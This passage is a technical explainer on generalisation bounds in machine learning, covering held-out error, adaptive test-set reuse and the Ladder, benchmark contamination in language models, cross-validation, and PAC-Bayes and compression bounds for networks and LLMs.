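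Langford calls the exact bound essentially perfectly tight because it fails for a share δ of samples and no fewer, as long as the true error is large enough for it to fail at all. He also warns against the common habit of reporting the held-out error plus or minus two estimated standard deviations. If a classifier makes no mistakes on ten examples, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so this method would put the true error at exactly zero.

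### Choosing the best of many models

People usually compare several models on the same held-out set and keep the best. That model's held-out error is then too optimistic because, as with training error, the same data was used to choose the model and to measure its error. With 10,000 examples the effect is modest, since the best of 1,000 random guessers typically has an error of about 48.4% instead of 50%.

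The correction is small. The k candidates form a finite class, fixed before anyone looks at the held-out set. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each candidate, so the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Solving for ε gives

ε = √( (ln k + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 held-out examples, the margin rises from ±0.014 for one model to ±0.023 for 1,000 models and ±0.030 for a million. The models may come from different classes, including classes with infinite VC dimension. Structural risk minimisation needed the VC dimension of each class to choose among the polynomial classifiers of degree 1, 2 and 3. Held-out data allows the same choice without those values, with a margin of ±0.035 for 2,000 emails.

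The ln k term is unavoidable. Blum and Hardt (2015) proved in *The Ladder* that no method of scoring k classifiers on n examples can have a worst-case error below the order of √(ln k / n), even if the classifiers are all fixed in advance. Analysts usually avoid reporting the winner's optimistic score by choosing the winner on one held-out set, the error on which is called validation error, and measuring it once on another, the test set. The formula for a single model then gives the margin on the test error.

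The correction also requires k to count every model tested. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users who compare two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let a small group of providers test several private variants and publish only the best one's score. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. Readers who see only the published score can't make the correction, because they don't know how many variants were tested.

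### When the next model depends on the last score

The formula with ln k assumes that the k candidates don't depend on what the held-out set contains. In practice, developers test a model, see the score, change something and test again. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes how common this is. Official test labels are often secret, so researchers tune their models on a public validation set and report results on it, as with ImageNet. The developers of the language models BERT and RoBERTa did this on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

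If the choice of each model depends on earlier scores, a guarantee for the last model has to cover every model that could have come last, not just the k that were tested. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, and each value might lead the developer to a different next model, so after k rounds there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) such models. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to k, so the margin grows roughly like √(k/n).

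Blum and Hardt describe an attack that reaches this rate. A contestant who knows nothing about the task submits k random lists of yes/no labels, keeps those that get more than half the labels right, and submits their majority vote. The vote combines the kept lists' slight advantages over chance, so the final list does better than guessing on the scored examples but not on any others. The table compares the attack's expected gain with the margin for candidates fixed in advance, for 10,000 hidden labels.

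| Submissions | Margin if all are fixed in advance | Apparent advantage over guessing from the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.21 |

This can happen without anyone intending an attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an ordinary-looking analysis with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features of pure noise. The analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. No classifier could truly do better than 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out set because that set had helped to pick the features. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not fix this, because it too would use the same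 data to choose the features and to score the result.

Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out set.

1. The analyst may use the training set freely, and submits each question, such as the accuracy of a classifier, to the algorithm.
2. The algorithm computes the answer on both sets.
3. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training answer.
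4. Otherwise it returns the held-out answer with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

As long as the analyst does not overfit the training set, the answers contain almost no information about the held-out examples. The proof uses differential privacy, a concept from data protection, which requires that replacing any single example barely changes the probability of any answer. In the simulation, Thresholdout stopped the overfitting to the held-out set, although its answers could be off by the threshold of 0.04.

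The theorem allows a number of questions exponential in n, provided the number that overfit grows more slowly than n², but its constants are large. To answer 1,000 questions to within 0.05 with 95% confidence and a budget of 100 overfitting questions, it requires about 690 million held-out examples. Using a fresh set of about 2,100 examples for each question would take 2.1 million in total. Dwork and colleagues used much smaller noise than the proof requires, and write that the theoretical settings are not meant for direct use.

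Blum and Hardt's remedy for competitions, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.05, the best score can improve only about 20 times, so the whole history of feedback has a short description however many submissions there are, which leaves few possible final models to cover. The leaderboard error then grows only with the logarithm of k, but it shrinks more slowly with n, like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2).

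For 10,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the proof guarantees that the best score is accurate to within about 0.16. The Ladder did better in practice, showing only a small bias under the attack. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. However, it relies on identifying who is submitting. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts that one contestant holds.

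### What happened to heavily used test sets

Researchers have reused some test sets for years without any of these safeguards. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues measured the effect in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew images from the original sources and followed the original labelling procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

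Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point, so chance cannot explain these drops. Either a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, or the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues argue that harder images, rather than tuning to the old test set, explain the drop in accuracy. The order of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less. If tuning were the cause, the latest models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most tuning. Each extra percentage point on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, they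 recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test, because the old and new examples come from the same source. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, whose scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions, looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy, and found little overfitting. Even among the top 10% of submissions, the two scores typically differed by less than one percentage point, although in large test sets differences this small were often too big to be due to chance.

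The coin-flip model accounts for the exceptions. In one competition, the public and private parts were not random splits of the same data. Another had a public test set of only 90 examples. A third had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. Recordings from one person are far from independent, so the effective n was much closer to 7 than to 4,000.

Real developers evidently don't behave like Blum and Hardt's attacker. One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that someone who ignores a score unless it clearly beats the previous best is in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Another explanation is that successful models are easy to describe. Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed in 2021 to count the bits needed to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but nothing that was learned from the test set. If b bits are enough, the model is one of at most 2ᵇ candidates fixed in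 advance, so b·ln 2 replaces ln k. A description of 100 bits gives a margin of ±0.027 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, no matter how many models the researchers tried. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the idea of compression to AI agents that do machine learning research.

Neither explanation is guaranteed to hold for newer benchmarks, which often report many scores for each model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the penalty for adaptive reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to the order of √k for k submissions. Looking only for clear improvements then gives much less protection, because a model can improve on the previous best under many different weightings of the criteria. The paper demonstrates this weakness with deliberate attacks on four language model benchmarks, but leaves open how often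 it arises in ordinary development.

### When the model has seen the test

Reusing a test set leaks information about it through the scores. A language model's training data can also contain the test examples themselves, because developers collect that data from the web, where many benchmarks are freely available with their answers. The model is then not independent of the held-out examples, so the first step of the coin-flip argument fails.

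In the extreme case, a model is trained on the test questions, and its score no longer measures how well it generalises. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes a version of BART, a small language model, that was deliberately trained this way. On nine of ten tasks, it beat the best model on HELM, a public leaderboard. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it scored 92.0%, against 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

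Contamination also occurs in models that developers release for general use. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave questions from 20 benchmarks to four publicly available base models, language models not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. Some models answered the question and then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test set that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval together with their official solutions, in one case including a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

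The paper then recalculated each model's average score, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. Two of the other averages fell by less than 1.5 points, and the fourth fell by 5.0.

The adjusted score is a floor, not an estimate of ability, because the model might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them. ERNIE solved all six HumanEval problems that it did not reproduce. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it got about 97% of the unreproduced questions right, compared with 98.6% overall. However, it may also have trained on some of these unreproduced questions and failed to write them out in full.

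Measuring how much exposure raises a score requires controlling the exposure. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new tasks, each with four possible answers and a secret fact that determines the right one. Two copies of each language model learned the secrets of opposite halves of the tasks, so exactly one copy had seen each secret. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Paraphrasing the tasks hardly reduced the effect, so removing exact copies of test questions from the training data would not be enough to prevent it. These figures do not apply to ordinary benchmarks, because a capable model can answer many ordinary questions without having seen them, whereas a model without the secret could only guess.

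Contamination after the main training stage is harder to prove. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents tasks on a computer and checks the results with hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's output while solving these tasks included rules that appear only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. On 89 programming tasks from another benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or starting code changed slightly. Such a drop could come from leaked answers, heavy training on similar tasks, or the changed tasks being harder.

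In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks have been reliable for ranking models but not for measuring their accuracy. When ImageNet dominated the field, models kept their order from one dataset to another even though their accuracy changed. Hardt thinks that web-scale training threatens the rankings too, because a worse model may have been trained on more of the test material. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

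### Cross-validation

Examples held out for testing can't be used for training, where they could have improved the classifier. This is tolerable with 10,000 emails, but a hospital that holds out 100 of its 500 patient records trains on a fifth less data and still knows the error only to within ±0.14.

K-fold cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. The analyst splits the data into K equal parts, trains K times on all but one part, measures the error on the part left out, which is different each time, and averages the K results. With 10,000 emails and K = 10, each classifier trains on 9,000 emails, and every email is used once for testing. In the lecture slides *VC Dimension*, Yanikoglu recommends a separate validation set when data are plentiful and cross-validation when they are scarce.

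The average error across the folds measures the learning algorithm more than it measures any one classifier. The classifier that goes into use is normally trained on all 10,000 emails, and no fold has tested it. Northeastern University's *Complexity of models* distinguishes the expected error of a classifier fitted to one particular training set from the average of that error over all possible training sets. Cross-validation estimates the second quantity, for training sets of 9,000 emails. The estimate tends to be slightly too high, because a classifier trained on 10,000 emails is usually a little better.

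A leave-one-out estimate can be far from the true error. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, and an artificial learner answers yes to everything if its training set has an odd number of yes labels, and no to everything if the number is even. Its true error is always 50%. If the full dataset has an odd number of yes labels, leaving out a yes makes the count even, so the learner answers no and is wrong. Leaving out a no keeps the count odd, so the learner answers yes and is wrong again. The estimated error is therefore 100%. By the same reasoning, the estimate is 0% if the full count is even. Averaged over many datasets, the estimate is 50%, which is correct, but it is off by 50 points on every dataset.

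Removing one training example affects real learners much less, and cross-validation usually works well for them. But any two of the ten training sets share 8,000 emails, so the mistakes are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to their average. Langford wrote in 2005 that only weak general guarantees were known for some variants of cross-validation, with stronger ones for particular learners such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

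### Limits of held-out evidence

Held-out error can be measured only after training. With VC theory, one can calculate before collecting any data that 1.5 million examples are enough to bring the gap below 0.01 for every linear classifier on 10 features. One can also calculate in advance how many held-out examples are needed to measure the error to within ±0.01 (about 18,400), but not how many training examples are needed to make the error small. Langford notes that, without further assumptions, his framework can't show whether learning is possible at all for a given problem. Developers often plot held-out error against the amount of training data and extend the curve, but no theorem guarantees that the error will keep following it.

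The guarantee also covers only the distribution that the held-out examples came from. When Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the ImageNet test set exactly, accuracy still fell by more than ten points, so the error on next year's emails may fall well outside the ±0.014 margin. Vapnik's bound has the same limitation. Even within the distribution, a low average error can hide a high error on a small group. If 1% of the emails are in Finnish, a test set of 10,000 contains about 100 of them, and the error on Finnish emails is known only to within ±0.14.

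Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on n independent held-out examples. If its true error is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This bound falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3, so with 95% confidence the true error is below about 3/n. A perfect score on 10,000 emails therefore shows only that the error rate is below about 0.03%, and a filter that handles a million emails a day could still make up to 300 mistakes a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent examples with no failures. If the developer finds a failure and repairs the classifier, the 3/n rule no longer applies to a perfect score on the same examples, because the developer designed the repair to pass them.

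Finally, held-out error does not explain why a classifier generalises. It easily distinguishes the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels from those they trained on random labels, which the VC bound cannot do. But it does not show which property of the network, the optimiser or the photographs caused the difference, so it gives no way to predict the error of a network that nobody has trained yet.

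## Do other generalisation bounds work where the VC bound fails?

Some do, but mostly for modified versions of the models people use. The alternatives replace the VC dimension h, which depends only on the model class, with a quantity that also depends on the inputs, the chosen classifier or the learning algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cites the vacuous VC bounds for large networks as the reason for this change.

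### Margins and the size of the weights

A linear classifier's margin on an example is how far its score lies on the correct side of the cut-off. In 1998 Peter Bartlett showed that if a large sigmoid network has small weights, its fat-shattering dimension, a margin-based version of the VC dimension, matters more than the VC dimension itself. His bound on the fat-shattering dimension depends on the size of the weights and the depth, but not on the number of units.

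The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Suppose its weight vector has length at most B, and every example lies within a distance R of the origin. For a margin γ chosen in advance, the true error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below γ, plus

2BR/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 emails, B = R = 1, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, these two terms add up to 0.21. Neither term depends on the number of features d, so the result is the same for ten features as for a million. With a million features, h = 1,000,001 and Vapnik's bound is vacuous.

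Each layer of a deep network can stretch the output of the layer before it, so the bounds contain the product of the layers' stretch factors. If each of ten layers can stretch its input threefold, the product is 59,049. The bounds shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so cancelling a factor of 59,049 takes about 3.5 billion times as many examples.

Norm-based bounds for transformers have similar problems. Yang and colleagues describe a 2023 bound by Trauger and Tewari that does not depend on the input length T but grows exponentially with depth. An earlier bound by Edelman and colleagues grows less steeply with the weight norms and grows with log T. A third bound grows only logarithmically with the norms, but the number of examples it requires grows with the square of the parameter count.

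None of these families has given a useful bound for a standard deep network. Dziugaite and Roy evaluated the best norm-based bounds of 2017 on trained ReLU networks and found them vacuous. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* that VC, margin and norm bounds were all vacuous by orders of magnitude.

### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity replaces h with the class's ability to fit random labels on the actual inputs. Give each of the n inputs a random label, find the classifier in the class with the lowest error e on those labels, and record 1 − 2e. The average over many random labellings is the complexity. It is 1 if the class fits every labelling and near 0 if it does little better than guessing. With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap of every classifier in the class is at most

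complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For the linear classifiers with short weights, we can calculate the fit to random labels without simulation by using scores instead of predicted labels. The scores match the random labels best when the weight vector points along the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its random label of +1 or −1. The random signs mostly cancel, so that average has a length of at most about R/√n. Multiplying by B gives BR/√n, which is the source of the margin bound above.

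Rademacher complexity depends on the real inputs but not on the real labels. The digit network with 600 hidden units fitted random labels almost perfectly, so the complexity of its class is about 0.986. The bound's second term adds 0.017 for 55,000 images, bringing the bound to just over 1.

### Stability of the learner

A learner is stable if replacing one training example barely changes its predictions. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff proved in 2002 that if the replacement changes the loss by at most β, whatever the dataset and the replaced example, then the expected generalisation gap is also at most β. This bound depends on β instead of the VC dimension h, so it holds however rich the model class is.

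Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer bounded β for SGD in 2016 by comparing two runs on datasets that differ in one example. Each step has a 1/n chance of drawing that example. Drawing it moves the two sets of weights apart by at most 2αG, where α is the step size and G limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are small enough, the other steps never increase the distance, so β is at most 2αG²t/n after t steps. With G = 1 and α = 0.01, this bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.20 after ten, for any number of parameters.

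Neural network losses are not convex, so later steps can enlarge an early difference, and the guarantee for them requires step sizes that shrink quickly. A more basic obstacle is that β must hold for every dataset, including those with random labels. The digit network had a gap of about 50 points on random labels, so β for its training procedure cannot be below about 0.5. Versions of stability that average over the actual data distribution avoid this problem, but they require estimating the average.

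### Counting the bits in a description

Description-length bounds replace h with the number of bits needed to write the classifier down. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a code that gives each classifier a string of bits, with no string the beginning of another. The values 2^(−b), where b is the length of each string, then add up to at most 1. The analyst can therefore give each classifier a share δ · 2^(−b) of the allowed failure chance. Hoeffding's inequality with that share gives, for all classifiers at once, a gap of at most

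√( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

If each description must also include its own length, b ln 2 grows by about 2 ln b. The code is fixed before training, but b is the number of bits that describe the classifier training finds. A huge network therefore gets a small bound if its description is short.

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained short descriptions of networks by training them in a compressed form from the start. For 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the steps could look like this.

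1. Generate the starting weights and a large random matrix from a fixed seed. Neither depends on the data, so they cost no bits.
2. Train only 1,000 numbers. Multiplying them by the matrix and adding the starting weights gives all the weights of the network.
3. Round each of the 1,000 numbers to one of seven values, which are also learned.
4. Encode the rounded numbers, using shorter codes for common values. At an average of 2.5 bits each, they take 2,500 bits.
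5. Add 184 bits for the seven values and how often each occurs.

The total is 2,684 bits. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap between training error and true error is √((1,860 + 16 + 3)/120,000) ≈ 0.125. With 95% confidence, a compressed network that gets 3% of its training images wrong therefore has a true error below about 15.5%. Guessing among ten digits gives an error of 90%.

The guarantee would be much stronger if the network made no training mistakes. A classifier with true error ε gets all n examples right with probability at most e^(−εn). Sharing δ in the same way would then limit the true error to 1,879/60,000, or 3.1%.

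Without compression, the bound is useless because it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. A network with 471,000 parameters of 32 bits each takes 15 million bits, which gives a bound of 9.3. Even with one bit per parameter, the bound is 1.65.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised classifier, which draws new weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. The analyst fixes another distribution P, the prior, before seeing the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) replaces h in the bound.

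The divergence is also a description length. Describing one exact draw from Q with a code built for P takes many bits, but most of that precision is unnecessary if any draw from Q would do. The divergence is the length that remains after subtracting the unnecessary bits, measured in nats of about 1.44 bits each.

For a randomised classifier with average training error q and average true error p, the bound states that

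q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

Dziugaite and Roy used this formula in 2017 to get the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They started from weights found by SGD and centred a normal distribution on each one. They then adjusted the centres and widths by gradient descent to minimise the bound. They centred the prior P on the network's random initial weights.

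For the digit network with 600 hidden units, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about one bit for every 63 parameters, which makes the right-hand side about 0.094. With a training error of 2.8% for the randomised network, the largest p that satisfies the inequality is 16.1%. Across the six networks, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%.

When Dziugaite and Roy trained the network on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound became vacuous. A measure that depends on the solution therefore separates training on true labels from training on random ones. The bounds for true labels are still loose, since the randomised networks had test errors of about 3.4%. They also do not cover the original SGD network, although its weights lay close to the centre of Q.

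### From digits to language models

Zhou and colleagues extended these results to ImageNet by combining PAC-Bayes with ordinary compression software. Their description of a network lists which weights are not zero, a small set of allowed values, and the value each remaining weight takes. Adding random noise to the weights saves more bits, because the network tolerates small changes. They bounded the error on ImageNet at 96.5%, only slightly below the 99.9% error of guessing among 1,000 classes. The bound applies to the compressed network with noise added.

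Lotfi and colleagues lowered the ImageNet bound to 93.5% with a description of 46.3 KB. By the simple formula, a description of that size adds about 32 percentage points to the training error, so the compressed network must misclassify most of its training images. The bound was 11.6% on MNIST, with a description of 0.38 KB, and 58.2% on CIFAR-10.

Training the prior on part of the data makes far lower bounds possible. With such priors, Lotfi and colleagues obtained error bounds of 1.4% on MNIST and 40.9% on ImageNet. They also tested a prior network directly on the rest of the training data, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to its error there gave bounds as good as earlier ones that used data-trained priors. These guarantees are therefore essentially held-out bounds.

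*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) treats each document as one example, because the tokens within it are not independent. It proves that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-type network, trained in compressed form, gets its top guess for the next token wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and the same method gave a vacuous bound for the ordinary GPT-2.

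In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count tokens instead. They compare the loss on each token with its expected value given all the tokens before it. These differences have an expected value of zero however strongly the tokens depend on one another, so Azuma's inequality can bound how far their average is from zero, as Hoeffding's does for independent examples.

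They applied this to LLaMA2 models with weights reduced to two bits each, using 1.2 trillion tokens of text. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the bound on the error of the top guess is 47.5%. By the simple formula, two bits per weight add only about 6 points, so most of the 47.5% is training error. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the weights add about 20 points and the bound rises to 58.3%.

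The guarantee covers a usable model, though not the original with full-precision weights. It limits the error if someone redraws the next token after the same contexts, not the error on new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that text allows many possible next tokens, so memorising the observed ones would not be enough to keep this error low. They estimated this error for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

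Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound. The new bound depends mainly on C, the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter and three bits per parameter, C is about 1/9. Earlier token-level bounds grew with √C, while the new one grows mainly with C because it accounts for how little the loss varies from token to token.

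Finzi and colleagues computed bounds for the Pythia models, a family with public training data. The bounds cover altered versions of these models, with the weights reduced to four bits and each prediction mixed with a small share of uniform guessing. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In their typical example, training loss is about 2 nats and the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is about 1.8, so expected loss is guaranteed to be below about 3.8. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.

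They explain why larger models generalise better by the finding that the information a model absorbs grows roughly as the square root of its parameter count. The training data grow in proportion to the parameters, so C should fall with scale. For the Pythia models, counting bits per parameter still gave better bounds, but they expect the other method to overtake it at around 20 billion parameters.

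| Work | Model and task | What the guarantee covers | Bound | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | 471,000 parameters, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Randomised network | 16.1% error | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | ImageNet | Compressed network with noise | 96.5% error | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | MNIST, ten digits | Compressed network | 11.6% error | 90% |
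| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | ImageNet | Compressed network | 93.5% error | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 type, next token | Compressed model, new documents | 96.41% error | 99.99% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2-7B, next token | Two-bit model, same contexts | 47.5% error | 99.99% |
| Finzi and colleagues, 2025 | Typical language model, next token | Altered low-precision model, same contexts | About 3.8 nats | 11 nats |

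One way to bound the error of the model in use is to bound the error of a simpler stand-in. The model's true error is at most the stand-in's true error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate can be estimated from fresh inputs without labels. If the compressed digit network has a true error below 11.6%, and the full network disagrees with it on at most 2% of inputs, the full network's error is below 13.6%. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) builds bounds from stand-ins whose own error can be bounded. Khoat Than and Dat Phan used a different method in 2025 and reported non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet networks without modifying them.

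### Keeping a few training examples

Sample compression describes a classifier by a few of its training examples. For boxes on d features, the learner can keep the positive examples with the smallest and largest value of each feature, at most 2d examples in all. The smallest box around them labels the whole training set correctly.

The classifier rebuilt from k chosen examples does not depend on the other n − k, which therefore act as a held-out set. There are C(n, k) ways to choose, so if the rebuilt classifier makes no mistakes on the others, its true error is at most

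(ln C(n, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k).

For 10 features, k = 20 and 10,000 emails, this is 1.5%. Blumer and colleagues' formula gives about 11% with h = 20.

In 1986 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth asked whether every class with finite h has a scheme like this in which the number of kept examples depends only on h. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) proved that it does, but the number in its scheme grows exponentially with h. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reduced this to the order of h² log² h examples, plus on the order of h log² h extra bits. An AI system built on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof without hints, for about $344.

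The proof fixes an order on the class in advance. The kept examples divide the class into groups whose members give those examples the same labels, and the first member of each group becomes its representative. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, there are few groups. The scheme adds examples until some weighted vote of the representatives is correct on every training example. Each round increases the entropy of the weights on the groups by at least a fixed amount. The number of groups limits that entropy, so the process stops after O(h log h) rounds, each adding O(h log h) examples. The decoder then uses a few labelled examples to determine how to weight the vote.

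The theorem shows that learnable classes always allow short summaries of their data. It does not improve the guarantee for learning, because the number of training examples it implies grows roughly like h²/ε, while Hanneke's learner needs only about h/ε. The constants are also so large that, for linear classifiers on 10 features (h = 11), the proof allows the scheme to keep about a trillion examples.

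Compression schemes for a whole class give no useful numerical bound for large networks. Without extra bits, such a scheme must keep at least h/5 examples in the worst case, where h is the VC dimension. For the digit network, h is at least 313,600, so the scheme must keep at least 62,720 examples, more than the 55,000 in the training set. The decoder also returns a weighted vote among many networks, so the guarantee would not cover the single trained network. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) gives schemes that return a single member of the class, but their size is exponential in h.

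No one has yet proved or disproved that keeping on the order of h examples is always enough. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) points out that a proof would link how much information a learner must keep to the parameter that determines how many examples it needs to learn.

### The case against uniform convergence

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalisation in deep learning, even if it is applied only to the classifiers that the learner produces. They measured several norm-based bounds and found that these could increase as the training set grew, because the weights grew too.

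They then constructed a linear example in which each input has a signal that reveals the label and thousands of random noise features. Gradient descent adds up the training examples, so its weights contain both the signal and the training noise. A new input's noise is nearly unrelated to the training noise, so the signal determines the prediction. Suppose the signal adds 4 to the correct label's score, and a training example's own noise adds another 32.

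If we reverse the noise in every training example but keep the labels, the memory contributes −32 instead of 32, so the score is −28 and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. The reversed dataset was just as likely to arise as the original. So for a typical dataset, the learner could have produced, by training on the reversed version, a classifier with a low true error but a 100% error on that dataset. A uniform convergence bound must also hold for this classifier, so it is vacuous.

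The argument concerns two-sided uniform convergence, in which training error must be close to true error in both directions. It does not rule out bounds on a nearby classifier. In the example, deleting the noise weights leaves a simple classifier that still works. Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied in 2020 by proposing to apply uniform convergence to a simplified classifier and to bound its difference from the original separately. The compression results above have the same form, which is why they cover altered models.

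### Do the measures track generalisation?

A valid bound can still be a poor guide to which network generalises better. Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested this in 2020 by comparing more than 40 measures with the actual generalisation gap in more than 10,000 convolutional networks, which varied in settings such as width, depth, learning rate and batch size.

The measure based on the VC dimension had a negative rank correlation with the generalisation gap, about −0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. It depends only on the architecture, so it cannot reflect the effects of learning rate or batch size, and the larger networks tended to have smaller gaps. Many norm-based measures also did poorly. Measures derived from PAC-Bayes, which are based on how much the weights can change before training error rises, were among the best.

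Correlations averaged over many experiments can hide failures. Later in 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues examined the worst cases for such measures instead of the average, and found that even the promising ones failed in some settings.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures, reports that the description length in the tight compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues (2022) barely changes with the number of training examples. It argues that when such a bound relies on a compressed model with a large training error, the bound reflects how good the compression is more than why the original network generalises.

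The bounds are still valid, and if the description length stays constant, the gap they allow shrinks as n grows. The 2022 paper also found that shuffling the pixels of each image made the bounds worse, which suggests that compressibility reflects structure in the data. But neither point shows that the original network works well because it can be compressed.

### No bound is tight everywhere

Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for overparameterised models, no bound computed only from the training set and the chosen classifier can be close to the true error for every learner and every distribution.

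Suppose a model class shatters 10n points, all equally likely, and a learner sees n examples and returns a classifier that fits them. If the classifier also labels every other point correctly, its true error is zero. If the correct labels of the unseen points are random, its true error is about 45%. The training set and the classifier are the same in both cases, so a bound computed from them is also the same, and it must be off by at least 22 percentage points in one of them.

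For bounds that also use knowledge of the learner, there is a trade-off between how well the learner learns and how tight the bound can be. A learner that always returns the same classifier has a tight bound but learns nothing. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if a learner does well on certain families of distributions, no bound can be tight for it on all distributions.

The theorem does not rule out a bound that is always valid and is tight on the data people care about. Description-length bounds are of this kind. They hold for every distribution, but they are small only when training finds a compressible classifier with few training errors. To guarantee that such a bound will be tight, a researcher has to state an assumption about the data, such as that a short description can capture the labels of photographs. Held-out error needs no such assumption because it uses labelled examples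 from outside the training set. In the example, a few dozen of these would be enough to distinguish an error of zero from one of 45%.
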